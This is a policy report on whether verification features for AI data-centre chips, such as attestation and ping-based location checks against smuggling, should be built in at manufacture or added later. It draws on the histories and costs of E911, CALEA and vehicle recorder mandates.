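# Building Verification into AI Chips at Manufacture or Adding It Later: Evidence from E911, CALEA and Vehicle Recorders

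## What is a capability mandate, and what would one require of AI chips?

A capability mandate is a legal duty to make equipment able to perform a stated function, whether or not its buyer wants that function. The US rules known as E911, for example, require mobile carriers to send an emergency caller's location to the 911 call centre. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone carriers to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. Other rules govern the car memory that stores speed and braking data from the seconds around a crash, and the devices that log truck drivers' hours.

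A great deal of equipment was already in use when these rules were introduced, so regulators had to decide whether to apply them only to new equipment or also to the installed base (the equipment already in use). Adding a feature to equipment already sold is called retrofitting, and exempting that equipment, temporarily or permanently, is called grandfathering. Lawmakers now face the same choice over AI chips, the data-centre processors (such as Nvidia's GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models.

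### Why governments want one for AI chips

The immediate reason is export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a thinly funded agency in the Commerce Department, enforces the restrictions. BIS can read licence applications and shipping papers, but it mostly can't track the chips after that, as they pass from the designer to server builders and distributors and then to scattered resellers. Erich Grunewald, who studies smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual diversion route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

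Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a think-tank estimate that 100,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By September 2026 that claim was hard to defend. In *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called the diversion "indisputable", though they could not estimate its size.

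In-person inspections are an imperfect check on chip exports. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines already sent to China, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Having the chip itself take part in the check is attractive because a secret number inside the silicon is much harder to copy than a sticker. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location features on advanced chips, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require them on exported chips.

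Longer-term proposals concern what chips compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would sign a count of their operations, so that a regulator could confirm whether a training run had crossed a reporting threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set such a threshold at 10^26 operations. Other versions would distinguish AI training from other work, confirm that a developer had run an agreed safety test, or cap the number of chips an owner could link together. The natural users would be governments that had agreed to limit AI development but did not trust one another to comply.

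For a location check, a chip has to identify itself and reply quickly. Counting its operations requires different hardware, a meter that the owner cannot reset. The performance counters on today's chips don't meet this requirement because users can reset them.

### What can still change, from design to data centre

Engineers can add almost anything at the design stage, such as a secure meter, a separate security processor, or encryption on the links between chips, but a major change to a chip's architecture typically takes two to three years. For example, Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 has circuits that encrypt traffic to the host computer, but O'Gara and colleagues thought it would probably need more of them to protect its connections to other GPUs. Nvidia offers that protection on the next generation, Blackwell.

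Fabrication fixes the chip's circuits and its boot ROM, a small read-only program inside the chip. The fuses can still be changed for a little longer. These are tiny elements that a voltage alters permanently, and manufacturers use them to write data that differ from one chip to the next. Nvidia, for example, burns a unique secret key into each GPU. In *Understanding Security*, a manual for its automotive chips, Nvidia tells customers to burn one particular fuse last because it blocks nearly all later burning.

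Packaging joins the processor to stacks of fast memory in a single unit. By this stage nobody can add circuits to the processor, but a manufacturer can protect the existing ones from tampering, for instance with materials that show whether the package has been opened or sensors that trigger the deletion of keys. Most research on such protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so any enclosure has to let the heat out.

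At board assembly, a manufacturer mounts the packaged chip beside its supporting components and can add a security chip without changing the processor. Some Nvidia hardware has a separate controller that checks the GPU's earliest firmware. For the switches in its GB200 systems, Nvidia keeps the identity key in the main chip, an external controller or a standard security chip called a trusted platform module, depending on the component.

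Manufacturers install firmware, the low-level software stored on a device, before sale and can update it afterwards. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study of Nvidia's GPUs, found that the company typically bundles the GPU's main firmware with the driver, the software the host computer uses to operate the GPU. A routine driver update can therefore add a new function to a chip sold years earlier.

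The chip then spends several years in a data centre; O'Gara and colleagues assume about three. Its maker can still issue signed firmware, operators can change settings, some of them without a firmware update, and regulators can build servers and registries around the chip. But the owner now has physical possession, and can decline an update or install it and then try to restore the old version. The H100 appears to have some protection against such rollback, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the protection is probably too weak and that new chips could be needed.

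### Secure boot, device keys and attestation

Most proposals rely on digital signatures. The holder of a private key, a long secret number, can use it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since.

Secure boot uses signatures to control which firmware a chip will run. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. A dedicated security processor starts from the boot ROM as soon as the power comes on. It checks the signature on a small loading program and runs it only if the signature is valid, and the loading program does the same for the main firmware. Because the boot ROM is read-only, an owner who wants to run altered firmware has to find a flaw somewhere in the sequence.

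A device key gives each chip an identity. Nvidia states in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that it fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture and never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host system. Nvidia certifies the matching public key, so an outsider can confirm that a signature came from a genuine Nvidia chip and identify the chip.

Attestation combines the two. At start-up the chip computes hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of its firmware and configuration. On request it returns them in a signed report. The verifier checks the certificate, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked it, checks the signature and compares each fingerprint with a reference list from Nvidia. A mismatch means the chip is not in the approved state.

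Nvidia offers this as a service to its customers. A bank that rents a GPU in somebody else's data centre can check the machine before sending it confidential data. A verification mandate would use the same parts, but they would have to resist the chip's owner, who has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. O'Gara and colleagues want the parts tested again with such an owner in mind. If an owner could read the key out of a chip in Shanghai and load it into a similar chip in Singapore, the Singapore chip would pass every check as if it were the Shanghai one.

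### Built in, dormant or added later

A built-in feature is present when the equipment leaves the factory. It may work from the first day, as secure boot does on the H100, or the hardware may be in place but switched off. The H100's confidential computing feature, which protects data while the chip processes it, was initially switched off. According to Edgeless Systems, a security software vendor, the chip reached the market in late 2022 and software first supported the feature in July 2023. Nvidia describes "off" as the standard mode, and an operator turns the feature on with a command and a reset.

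Some features already built into a chip's hardware cannot be turned on in the field. On Nvidia's automotive chips, for example, a manufacturer has to enable secure boot in the factory, and no later update can do it. Whether a dormant feature can be enabled later depends on whether the last step takes software or a fuse.

A retrofit uses software, firmware or extra hardware to supply a function that the equipment lacked at sale. It can be hard to distinguish from a dormant feature. According to AI Frontiers, adding a location check to Nvidia's chips would require only a firmware update, because the chips already have the necessary communication hardware. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a former Intel firmware engineer, did not expect the update to be much work.

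### Ping-based location verification

GPS is an unreliable way to locate AI chips because its signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls, and researchers have built a device costing about $200 that fakes them. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) instead proposes timing a chip's replies to messages from landmark servers, which are ordinary servers in known places. CSET compared the candidate methods in 2026 and also favoured this one, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Nvidia is developing its own version.

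1. A landmark server sends the chip a message containing a fresh random number and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server records the time of arrival and checks the signature. A valid signature ties the reply to that particular chip, and the fresh number rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a distance.

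Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half the time counts. If T is the round trip in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

D = 200 × T / 2

A 10 ms round trip allows 5 ms each way and puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

This is only an upper bound. A chip more than 1,000 km away cannot reply over fibre in 10 ms, but a chip in the next room can take that long if the network is slow. Internet traffic queues at busy points and follows routes agreed between network companies. In an IAPS example, data travel 11,050 km, through Stockholm and Munich, between Moscow and a server in New York 7,500 km away. Average round trips from Seoul to Shanghai take about as long as those from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far. A slow reply therefore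 does not show whether a chip is near or far, and an owner who deliberately delays replies only widens the circle in which the chip might be.

IAPS works through an example with real network timings. Suppose the nearest landmark is in Osaka and a licensed chip is in Tokyo. The one-way time is 4.665 ms, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A corner of North Korea is within that distance, but IAPS thinks a reply that fast from there is extremely unlikely. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the bound to 4,848 km. This doesn't show that the chip is in China, but the regulator can no longer rule it out, which is reason enough to investigate.

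The bound assumes that replies travel at fibre speed, but a determined owner might send them by radio or laser link at close to 300 km per millisecond. A regulator could use that higher speed to calculate a bound that no one can physically beat, though this would cause more false alarms. The chip that really is in Tokyo would then have a bound of about 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. After some trials with real ping times, IAPS suspected that the stricter test might fail chips whose owners report their location truthfully more than half the time.

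Geography matters as much as the choice of speed. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, so a server next to a chip in Seoul must get a reply within 6 ms to rule out Qingdao. Gdansk is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a server there must get a reply within 1 ms. Using more servers narrows down the location, because the chip must lie inside the circle set by each server's reply time. None of this works until somebody installs the chip and connects it to a network, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip diverted in transit or from a warehouse sends no signal.

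### Four measures for comparing mandates

A chip mandate can be compared with a telephone or vehicle mandate on four measures. The first is cost, which covers what makers, owners and governments spend on design, on each unit and on running the system afterwards, including landmark servers. The second is speed of adoption, the share of the installed base with a working feature at a given time after the rule takes effect. Speed matters a good deal for AI chips because their installed base is growing fast. O'Gara and colleagues favour retrofits partly because every delay adds to the number of chips without the feature.

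Security side effects are weaknesses that a required function creates and that people the law was not meant to help can exploit, such as a thief who uses a new reporting channel to reach a company's data. Evasion means escaping the function by tampering with it, faking its output, refusing the update, or keeping older equipment that the rule exempts. How well a feature must resist evasion depends on who is trying to evade it. IAPS distinguishes companies that strongly fear discovery, shell companies that will spend heavily as long as nobody notices, and states that don't care whether they are noticed. It thinks even GPS might be enough for the first group.

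## What did the emergency-call, wiretap and vehicle-recorder rules require, and of which equipment?

Depending on the rule, regulators put the legal duty on telephone carriers, carmakers or trucking companies. That choice strongly affected whether a rule reached old equipment. A carrier can alter its own network at any time, and a trucking company has access to its trucks, but a carmaker has no such access to cars it has already sold.

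### E911: locating phones from the network or from inside the phone

A 911 call centre that receives a call from a landline can usually see the caller's address, because the telephone company keeps a record of where each line ends. A mobile phone has no fixed address, so call centres had to ask mobile callers where they were. By 1994 Americans were making almost 18 million mobile calls a year to 911 and similar numbers. In June 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and radio services, adopted rules to change this. Its *Revision of the Commission's Rules To Ensure Compatibility with Enhanced 911* gave mobile carriers two sets of duties.

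In Phase I, carriers had 18 months from the rules' effective date to start passing on the caller's number and the location of the cell site that had picked up the call. Phase II gave them five years, until 1 October 2001, to start reporting the phone's latitude and longitude to within 125 metres in 67% of cases. They were to calculate this accuracy by root mean square, which squares each error before averaging and so gives large errors extra weight. The FCC had first proposed requiring height above ground as well, but dropped the idea because carriers would have struggled to provide it within five years and because it would seldom have helped rescuers outside the downtowns of major cities.

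The rules covered cellular carriers, the newer digital services known as PCS, and some mobile radio companies that competed with them. Satellite phone services and local dispatch radio were exempt. A covered carrier had to act only if a call centre asked for the service and could use the data, and only if some mechanism existed for recovering the costs. There was no federal money, and the FCC did not say what the mechanism should be. It expected state and local governments to do something similar to what they had done for landline 911, which they had paid for through taxes and surcharges on phone bills.

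The FCC's original proposal also raised the possibility of regulating phones, with cut-off dates after which nobody could make, import or market phones that failed the standard, and warning labels for those phones. Carriers and manufacturers unanimously opposed this. By 1996 the mobile industry's trade association and the main public-safety groups had agreed that carriers would probably do the work in their networks, for example by triangulating a phone's signal from several towers, so the FCC did not regulate phones. In practice, the 1996 rule was purely a retrofit, in which carriers would add equipment to their networks to make phones already in use locatable.

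By 1999, manufacturers had made good progress on phones that could help to locate themselves, for instance with GPS. Carriers could not rely on these phones under the 1996 rule, because it required carriers to locate all 911 calls in an area from a fixed date and, as the FCC acknowledged, customers would replace their phones only gradually. The FCC's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999) therefore let carriers choose between locating calls with network equipment and using the phones themselves, and gave each approach its own schedule.

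A carrier that chose the network route, which required no new phones, had to cover half of its service area or population by 1 October 2001 or within six months of a call centre's request, whichever was later. It had to cover the rest by 1 October 2002 or within 18 months of the request, again whichever was later.

A carrier that chose the handset route had to start selling location-capable phones by 1 March 2001, whether or not any call centre had asked for locations. These phones had to make up half of new activations by 1 October 2001 and 95% of new digital activations a year later. Once a call centre made a request, the carrier had at least six months to upgrade its network, begin sending locations to the centre and make every newly activated phone in the area location-capable. It then had until the end of 2004, or two years from the request if that was later, to make "reasonable efforts"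 to get such a phone to every subscriber. For people who still had old phones, the carrier could use the cell site's location or the best other method available.

The two routes also had different accuracy standards:

- Network-based location had to be within 100 metres for 67% of calls and 300 metres for 95%.
- Handset-based location had to be within 50 metres for 67% of calls and 150 metres for 95%.

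Halving the radius cuts the area rescuers may have to search by three quarters, from about 3.1 hectares to 0.8. The FCC set a stricter standard for handsets and required sales to start early to make up for the years when some callers would still have old phones. In effect, it accepted slower coverage in return for better performance. AI chips could involve the same tradeoff, since a firmware update might reach old chips quickly while new hardware worked better.

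The FCC classed a location method as handset-based if the phone needed special hardware or software, even if the network also needed changes. By that definition, the ping-based checks proposed for AI chips are a handset method. The FCC's handset schedule had to wait for people to buy new phones, but these checks would not have to wait for people to buy new equipment.

The handset schedule changed before it took effect. Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson asked for a substantial delay, and the FCC granted a small one. The revised rule, in the Federal Register (2000), moved the start of sales to 1 October 2001. Location-capable phones had to make up 25% of new activations by the end of that year, 50% by mid-2002 and all new digital activations by the end of 2002. The FCC also replaced the vague duty of reasonable efforts with a requirement that 95% of a carrier's subscribers have location-capable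 phones by the end of 2005. Subscribers had no duty to replace their old phones and could even take them to another carrier. Whether a carrier met the 95% requirement therefore depended partly on when its customers chose to buy new phones (a later section looks at how many carriers met it).

The FCC allowed one carrier, VoiceStream, to combine the two approaches. VoiceStream wanted to use phones that compare the arrival times of signals from several towers, which required changes to both the phones and the network. As a condition, its network had to provide a rough location for every caller, including those with older phones, by the end of 2001, accurate to within 1,000 metres for 67% of calls. New phones had to be built to meet the 100-metre standard from October 2001 and the 50-metre standard from October 2003.

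In December 1999 the FCC also dropped the condition that carriers must have a way to recover their costs, because it had found that the condition was seriously holding up Phase I. Under the new rule (FCC, 1999), only the call centre needed a funding mechanism, for its own costs. Two petitioners, including the Rural Cellular Association, asked for the old condition back. The FCC refused in *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (2000), and a federal appeals court upheld the change in 2001. States could still reimburse carriers, but a carrier could no longer wait for the money before starting work. In 2015 the FCC adopted a 50-metre standard for all carriers, to take effect in stages.

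### CALEA: a dividing line at 1 January 1995

Investigators found it increasingly hard to carry out court-ordered wiretaps as telephone networks became digital and mobile. The U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) requires carriers to keep such wiretaps possible. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them without picking up anyone else's. It must also be able to provide call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled, where this is "reasonably available", and deliver both in a form that investigators can receive away from the carrier's premises. It must do this unobtrusively and protect the privacy of communications that the order does not cover.

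The Act also requires a court order or other lawful authority for any interception inside a carrier's switching premises, and one of the carrier's own employees must take a deliberate step to activate it. Congress evidently saw that a built-in wiretap function could be misused.

CALEA's requirements fall mainly on carriers, including mobile carriers. Equipment makers have to supply the necessary features in reasonable time and at a reasonable charge. The Act does not cover private networks or "information services", such as email storage. Carriers had four years to comply, until 25 October 1998, though the FCC later extended the deadline to 30 June 2000.

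CALEA treated equipment differently according to whether a carrier had deployed it by 1 January 1995, about ten weeks after the Act became law. A carrier did not have to modify equipment deployed by that date unless the Attorney General agreed to pay all reasonable costs directly associated with the work. If the government didn't pay, the law treated the equipment as compliant until the carrier replaced it, significantly upgraded it or otherwise made major modifications. Congress authorised $500 million for these payments over fiscal years 1995 to 1998. The Act thus grandfathered older equipment, but let the government pay to modify the switches it considered worth the cost.

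Carriers paid to make any equipment they deployed after January 1, 1995 compliant. They could ask the FCC to rule that compliance was not "reasonably achievable" for particular equipment, and the FCC had to weigh ten specified factors, including the effect on household phone rates and how far the equipment's design had progressed before 1995. If the FCC agreed, the Attorney General could pay the extra cost or let the equipment count as compliant.

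The dividing line was much earlier than the compliance date. A carrier that installed a switch in 1996 was buying equipment that would have to support wiretaps by 1998, but the industry was still writing the technical standard. If the switch lacked the required functions, the carrier would have to add them later at its own expense. Ameritech, a regional telephone company, worried that carriers would also have to pay for older switches. In comments summarised in the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999), it objected that the FBI's proposed definition of a "significant upgrade" was so broad that it would shift much of that cost to them. Carriers upgrade switches routinely, so a broad definition could cover many older ones.

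The Act does not authorize law enforcement agencies to require a specific design of equipment or service, or to prohibit a carrier or manufacturer from adopting one. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. If customers encrypt their own calls, the carrier can meet its obligation by handing over the encrypted signal.

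The Act let industry write the detailed requirements first. A carrier or manufacturer that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant (a safe harbour). Between 1995 and 1997, a committee of the Telecommunications Industry Association wrote one, J-STD-025, for landline, cellular and PCS networks. It described the services a carrier had to support and the interfaces for delivering intercepted calls to investigators.

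Neither side was satisfied. The Justice Department and the FBI said the standard was missing nine capabilities, which became known as the "punch list". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said it went too far by including location information and packet data, the form in which internet traffic travels. The Act let either side petition the FCC, and the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999) settled the dispute in August of that year. It added six of the nine:

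- the content of conference calls that the target sets up, including what people on hold say;
- messages showing who joins, leaves or is on hold in a conference call;
- signals that the target sends to use features such as call forwarding;
- tones and messages that the network sends to the target, such as a busy signal;
- time stamps that match call records to recordings;
- digits that the target dials after connecting to another carrier.

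The FCC rejected the other three, two of which would have shown investigators whether the wiretap was still working. Carriers had to meet the undisputed parts of the standard by 30 June 2000. The FCC allowed investigators with the proper authority to receive the cell site at the start and end of a call but did not require carriers to track phones continuously. It set a deadline of 30 September 2001 for packet data but no detailed technical requirement, because the industry's method would have handed over the content of messages even when a court had authorised only the addressing information.

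The government still influenced technical decisions despite the ban on dictating designs. The FBI couldn't order a manufacturer to build a particular feature, but it could ask the FCC to add the feature to the standard, and the FCC did so in six of nine cases.

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply the Act to internet services. The Act allowed the FCC to cover a service that replaces "a substantial portion" of local telephone service, if this is in the public interest. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) interpreted the phrase broadly, requiring only that a service replace a significant function for an individual subscriber. The FCC rejected some commenters' argument that the service also had to be in widespread use. Broadband qualified because in 1994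 people had reached the internet by dialling up over a telephone line. Internet telephony that connects to the ordinary phone network also qualified. Providers had 18 months from 14 November 2005, or until 14 May 2007, to comply.

The FCC kept the 1995 cutoff when it extended the Act to broadband. In a follow-up order in 2006, it held carriers responsible for the costs of equipment deployed after 1 January 1995 and declined to create a national surcharge to cover them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. Nearly all broadband equipment was newer than that, so a company that had bought its routers in 2003, before the extension, had to make them comply at its own expense. A federal appeals court upheld the extension in June 2006.

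### Crash recorders: a standard in the US, a requirement in the EU

Carmakers were putting event data recorders in cars, usually in the module that controls the airbags, before any rule covered them. The recorders stored different data in different formats, which made them less useful to crash investigators. In August 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, adopted a rule, 49 CFR Part 563, to standardise them. Carmakers could still sell cars without recorders, but any recorder they installed in a light vehicle built on or after 1 September 2010 had to meet the standard. NHTSA later pushed the date back to September 2012.

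Part 563 requires every covered recorder to store 15 items, including the car's speed, throttle position and brake use in the five seconds before the crash, whether the driver wore a seat belt, and when the front airbags went off. The data have to survive NHTSA's standard crash tests. The carmaker must make sure that a tool for reading the data is on the market within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale, and must tell owners about the recorder in the manual. Carmakers bore the costs, and the rule did not apply to cars already on the road.

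Regulation 2019/2144 made the recorder itself compulsory in the EU. From 6 July 2022 a carmaker could not get approval for a new type of car or van without one, and from 7 July 2024 nobody could register a new car or van without one. The two-year gap let carmakers update or retire models already in production. The requirement applies to new types of truck and bus from January 2026 and to all new trucks and buses from January 2029. Drivers cannot switch the recorder off, but it may not store anything that identifies the individual car or its owner. The regulation does not require anyone to add a recorder to an older vehicle.

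### Logging devices and tachographs: trucks already on the road

Congress ordered a US rule on electronic logging devices in 2012, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration issued it in December 2015. Truck and bus companies had until 18 December 2017 to replace most drivers' paper logs with the devices. The rule put no duty on truck makers. A company could buy a device from any supplier on the agency's list and connect it to the engine of a truck it already owned, at its own expense. Limits on drivers' hours apply to every truck, so a rule confined to new trucks would have left most drivers on paper logs for years.

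The device automatically records when the engine is running, when the truck is moving, how far it has gone and where it is. The location is accurate to about one mile, or ten miles during personal use. Suppliers test and certify their own devices.

The rule grandfathered two kinds of equipment. Companies that already had an older type of automatic recorder could keep using it until 16 December 2019. Trucks from before model year 2000 were exempt indefinitely, because many of their engines lack the electronics that a logging device needs to read. The rule also exempted drivers who keep logs on no more than 8 days in any 30, and those delivering the vehicle they are driving.

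European trucks had carried tachographs for decades when the EU adopted the smart tachograph in Regulation 165/2014. It records the truck's position by satellite at the start and end of the working day and at intervals in between, and can send data to roadside inspectors by short-range radio. New trucks had to have one from 15 June 2019. The original plan gave existing trucks another 15 years, until 2034, and required the change only for those working outside the country where they were registered.

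The EU abandoned this slow schedule in 2020. Regulation 2020/1054 introduced a second version of the smart tachograph, which also records border crossings, and required it in new trucks from 21 August 2023. Trucks used across borders with an analogue or older digital tachograph had to switch by the end of 2024, and those with the first smart version had to switch by August 2025. An operator that bought a compliant truck in June 2019 and used it across borders therefore had to fit a new device about six years later. Truck owners paid for the replacements. Trucks that never leave their home country can keep the old device, so the exemption depends on how the owner uses the truck, not only on the equipment's age.

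### The rules by point of application

The dates in this table are the first ones each rule set, unless it says otherwise.

| Point of application | Rule | First deadline | Equipment already in use | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | E911, handset route (1999) | Sales from March 2001 | Owners could keep old phones; carriers had to aim for all subscribers by the end of 2004 | Carriers and phone buyers, with state or local funding in some places |
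| Factory | Part 563 (US, 2006) | September 2010, only if the car has a recorder | Exempt | Carmakers |
| Factory | EU crash recorder (2019) | July 2022 for new types, July 2024 for all new cars and vans | Exempt | Carmakers |
| Factory | EU smart tachograph (2014) | June 2019 | Covered by a separate retrofit rule | Truck buyers |
| Network | E911, network route (1996, revised 1999) | October 2001 | Covered, with no change to the phone | Carriers; a recovery mechanism was a precondition until the FCC removed it |
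| Network | CALEA, equipment deployed by 1 January 1995 | October 1998, if the government paid | Exempt until replaced or significantly upgraded | Federal government |
| Network | CALEA, later equipment | October 1998 | Covered | Carriers |
| Network | CALEA, broadband and internet telephony (2005) | May 2007 | Covered | Providers |
| Vehicle in use | US electronic logging devices (2015) | December 2017 | Covered, except trucks from before model year 2000 | Truck and bus companies |
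| Vehicle in use | EU tachograph retrofit (2014, brought forward 2020) | 2034, then end of 2024 | Covered if used across borders | Truck owners |

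## How much more does a feature cost when it is added after sale?

The cost of a required feature starts with design, which the maker pays for once, however many units it sells. Each unit then needs a part or a software licence. Equipment already in use also needs installation, which may mean a technician's visit or a day out of service. After that come running costs, such as servers, subscriptions and staff to act on the results. For N units over T years,

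total cost = D + N × (u + i) + T × m

where D is the design cost, u the part or licence for each unit, i the cost of installing it in each unit, and m the yearly upkeep of the whole system.

Building a feature in cuts i almost to nothing, because workers are assembling the unit anyway. It often leaves m unchanged, since a location check needs servers however old the chip is. It can raise or lower D, because a maker that retrofits may have to write a version for every old model still in use, but new software can be far cheaper to design than a new circuit.

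### CALEA: how the FBI spent the money

CALEA is the best-documented retrofit in the three histories because Congress required regular audits of the spending. Congress authorised $500 million to modify pre-1995 telephone switches, the specialised computers that connect calls. But about four fifths of the money arrived in fiscal 2000 and 2001, after the original 1998 compliance deadline, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006).

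The FBI, which ran the programme, bought "right-to-use" licences from the switch manufacturers rather than reimbursing each carrier separately. The licences let any carrier with those manufacturers' switches have the wiretap software free. The FBI hoped for a volume discount, and its general counsel argued that manufacturers would otherwise profit from selling to carriers, who would pass the bill to the government. The manufacturers first asked for $734 million and settled for about $450 million. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004) lists approximate payments of $189 million to Lucent, $113 million to Nortel, $60 million to Siemens, $55 million to Motorola and $30 million to AG Communications.

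The auditors offered no opinion on whether $450 million was a fair price, because the manufacturers refused to give the FBI adequate cost information. Four years later they still could not judge it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) gives the final accounts. The FBI spent $451.7 million on licences and $7.5 million on deployment, activation and testing, and Congress took back $40.3 million in 2007, leaving $5,037 in the fund.

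Even with a licence, a carrier had to install the software and switch it on before a wiretap was possible. By early 2004 the fund had paid for this work only once, when it gave Qwest, a regional telephone company, $2.2 million to prepare its Salt Lake City network for the 2002 Winter Olympics. Qwest received another $4 million for the same work from the FBI's counterterrorism budget. In early 2004 the FBI estimated that carriers had activated the software on 10 to 20% of landline switches, about half of the older mobile switches and 90% of the newer ones.

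Those percentages are unreliable. The FBI had no count of compliant switches, so it assumed any carrier that had stopped asking for extensions had complied. The auditors could not vouch for this method, since even the FCC did not have a full list of carriers.

Five landline carriers told the auditors in the 2006 review that all 1,285 of their newer switches were compliant, but that only 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones (39%) were. One carrier had activated the software on all 634 of its older switches, and another on none of its 1,900. Carriers whose older switches were not all compliant said they were waiting for the FBI to pay.

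Activating the software was cheap, at least at the carriers that reached a deal. In September 2005 the FBI agreed to pay one carrier $2.9 million for 1,158 switches and another $1.6 million for 667, or about $2,500 a switch. At that price, activating the software on the other 2,511 older switches in the auditors' survey would have cost about $6.3 million, less than 2% of what the FBI had already spent on licences. The FBI had finished buying the licences in April 2003, and much of the software then sat unused while the FBI and the carriers argued over a comparatively small sum.

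Other networks may have been harder to upgrade. SBC, one of the largest telephone companies, objected that the FBI had tested Siemens's software with a small rural carrier whose network was nothing like SBC's. Carriers also complained that they had received flawed wiretap software from manufacturers in the past and had to fix it at considerable expense.

### Why the CALEA estimates were so far apart

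| Source of the estimate | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone industry | Before the 1994 Act | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| FBI | Not stated | $500 million to $1 billion |
| Telephone industry | 1998 to 1999 | $1.3 billion |
| FBI, for further work | December 2003 | $204 million more |
| Actual federal spending from the fund | 1997 to 2007 | $459 million |

The last row understates the full cost of CALEA because it leaves out what carriers spent themselves. The money in that row also didn't cover everything the FBI wanted. The extra $204 million would have covered deployment in high-priority areas and other work, such as locating mobile phones.

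The carriers GTE, SBC and Verizon together asked for more than the entire $500 million, although GTE wrote its proposal before the FBI had bought the licences. The SBC and Verizon proposals already took the free software into account. The auditors removed the individual amounts from the published report.

In one later proposal that is public, a carrier asked for $170 million to activate the software on its older switches, which the FBI called completely unjustified. At $2,500 each, that sum would have covered 68,000 switches. In 2000, about 1,400 carriers together had enrolled only 10,784 switches in the FBI's first deployment scheme. The number of switches alone seems unlikely to explain the price, though the carrier may have included other work.

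Carriers could hold out for more money without losing anything, because the Act treated an older switch as compliant until the government agreed to pay. Manufacturers also had a strong bargaining position as the obvious suppliers of software for their own switches, and they kept their costs secret.

The same thing could happen with AI chips. A GPU with secure boot runs only firmware that its maker has signed, so a government offering to pay for a retrofit would have one possible seller. If regulators instead made the update a condition of future sales, the maker would bear the cost and have good reason to keep it down.

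Only part of the $450 million paid for retrofitting, because the licences covered newer switches as well as older ones. The FBI therefore paid for software on newer equipment, whose costs the Act had largely left to carriers. Manufacturers would have had to write the software even if Congress had exempted every old switch. One carrier estimated the development time at 18 to 24 months.

As a rough estimate of how much of the cost was fixed, the licences come to about $42,000 for each of the 10,784 enrolled switches, compared with $2,500 per switch for activation. The true licence cost per switch could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how many switches eventually used the licences. Even so, the software was clearly the expensive part, and once the government had decided to buy it for everyone, it had to buy it for new equipment too.

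The FBI reduced the cost of installation by letting carriers add the software during their normal upgrades instead of in a special round, though this meant some switches got it later. In return, carriers had to give the FBI their schedules and could not delay work in the places that mattered most to investigators.

By 2006, delay had made some of the CALEA upgrades less useful. Almost 90% of wiretaps were on mobile phones, while most of the switches not yet upgraded were for landlines. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General advised the FBI to reconsider before spending its remaining $45 million on them. A retrofit for AI chips could also come too late to be worth its price, because owners may replace the chips after about three years.

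### Vehicles and phones

The cost gap between built-in and added features appears much larger for vehicle recorders. In a 2012 proposal to make crash recorders compulsory, NHTSA estimated that adding one to a new car that lacked it would cost about $20. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration put the yearly cost of an electronic logging device at $165 to $832 per truck, with the most popular device at $495. A year of logging with that device cost about 25 times as much as a crash recorder that would last as long as the car.

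Most of that difference comes from the equipment and service each device needs, not from when it is installed. A car's airbag module already contains sensors and a processor, so a recorder needs little more than memory and software. A logging device has to work out when and where a truck is moving, let the driver enter duty status, and transfer the records to inspectors. Many suppliers also charge a monthly fee. A truck maker that built the same functions into a new truck would still have to provide most of that equipment, and somebody would still have to pay for the service.

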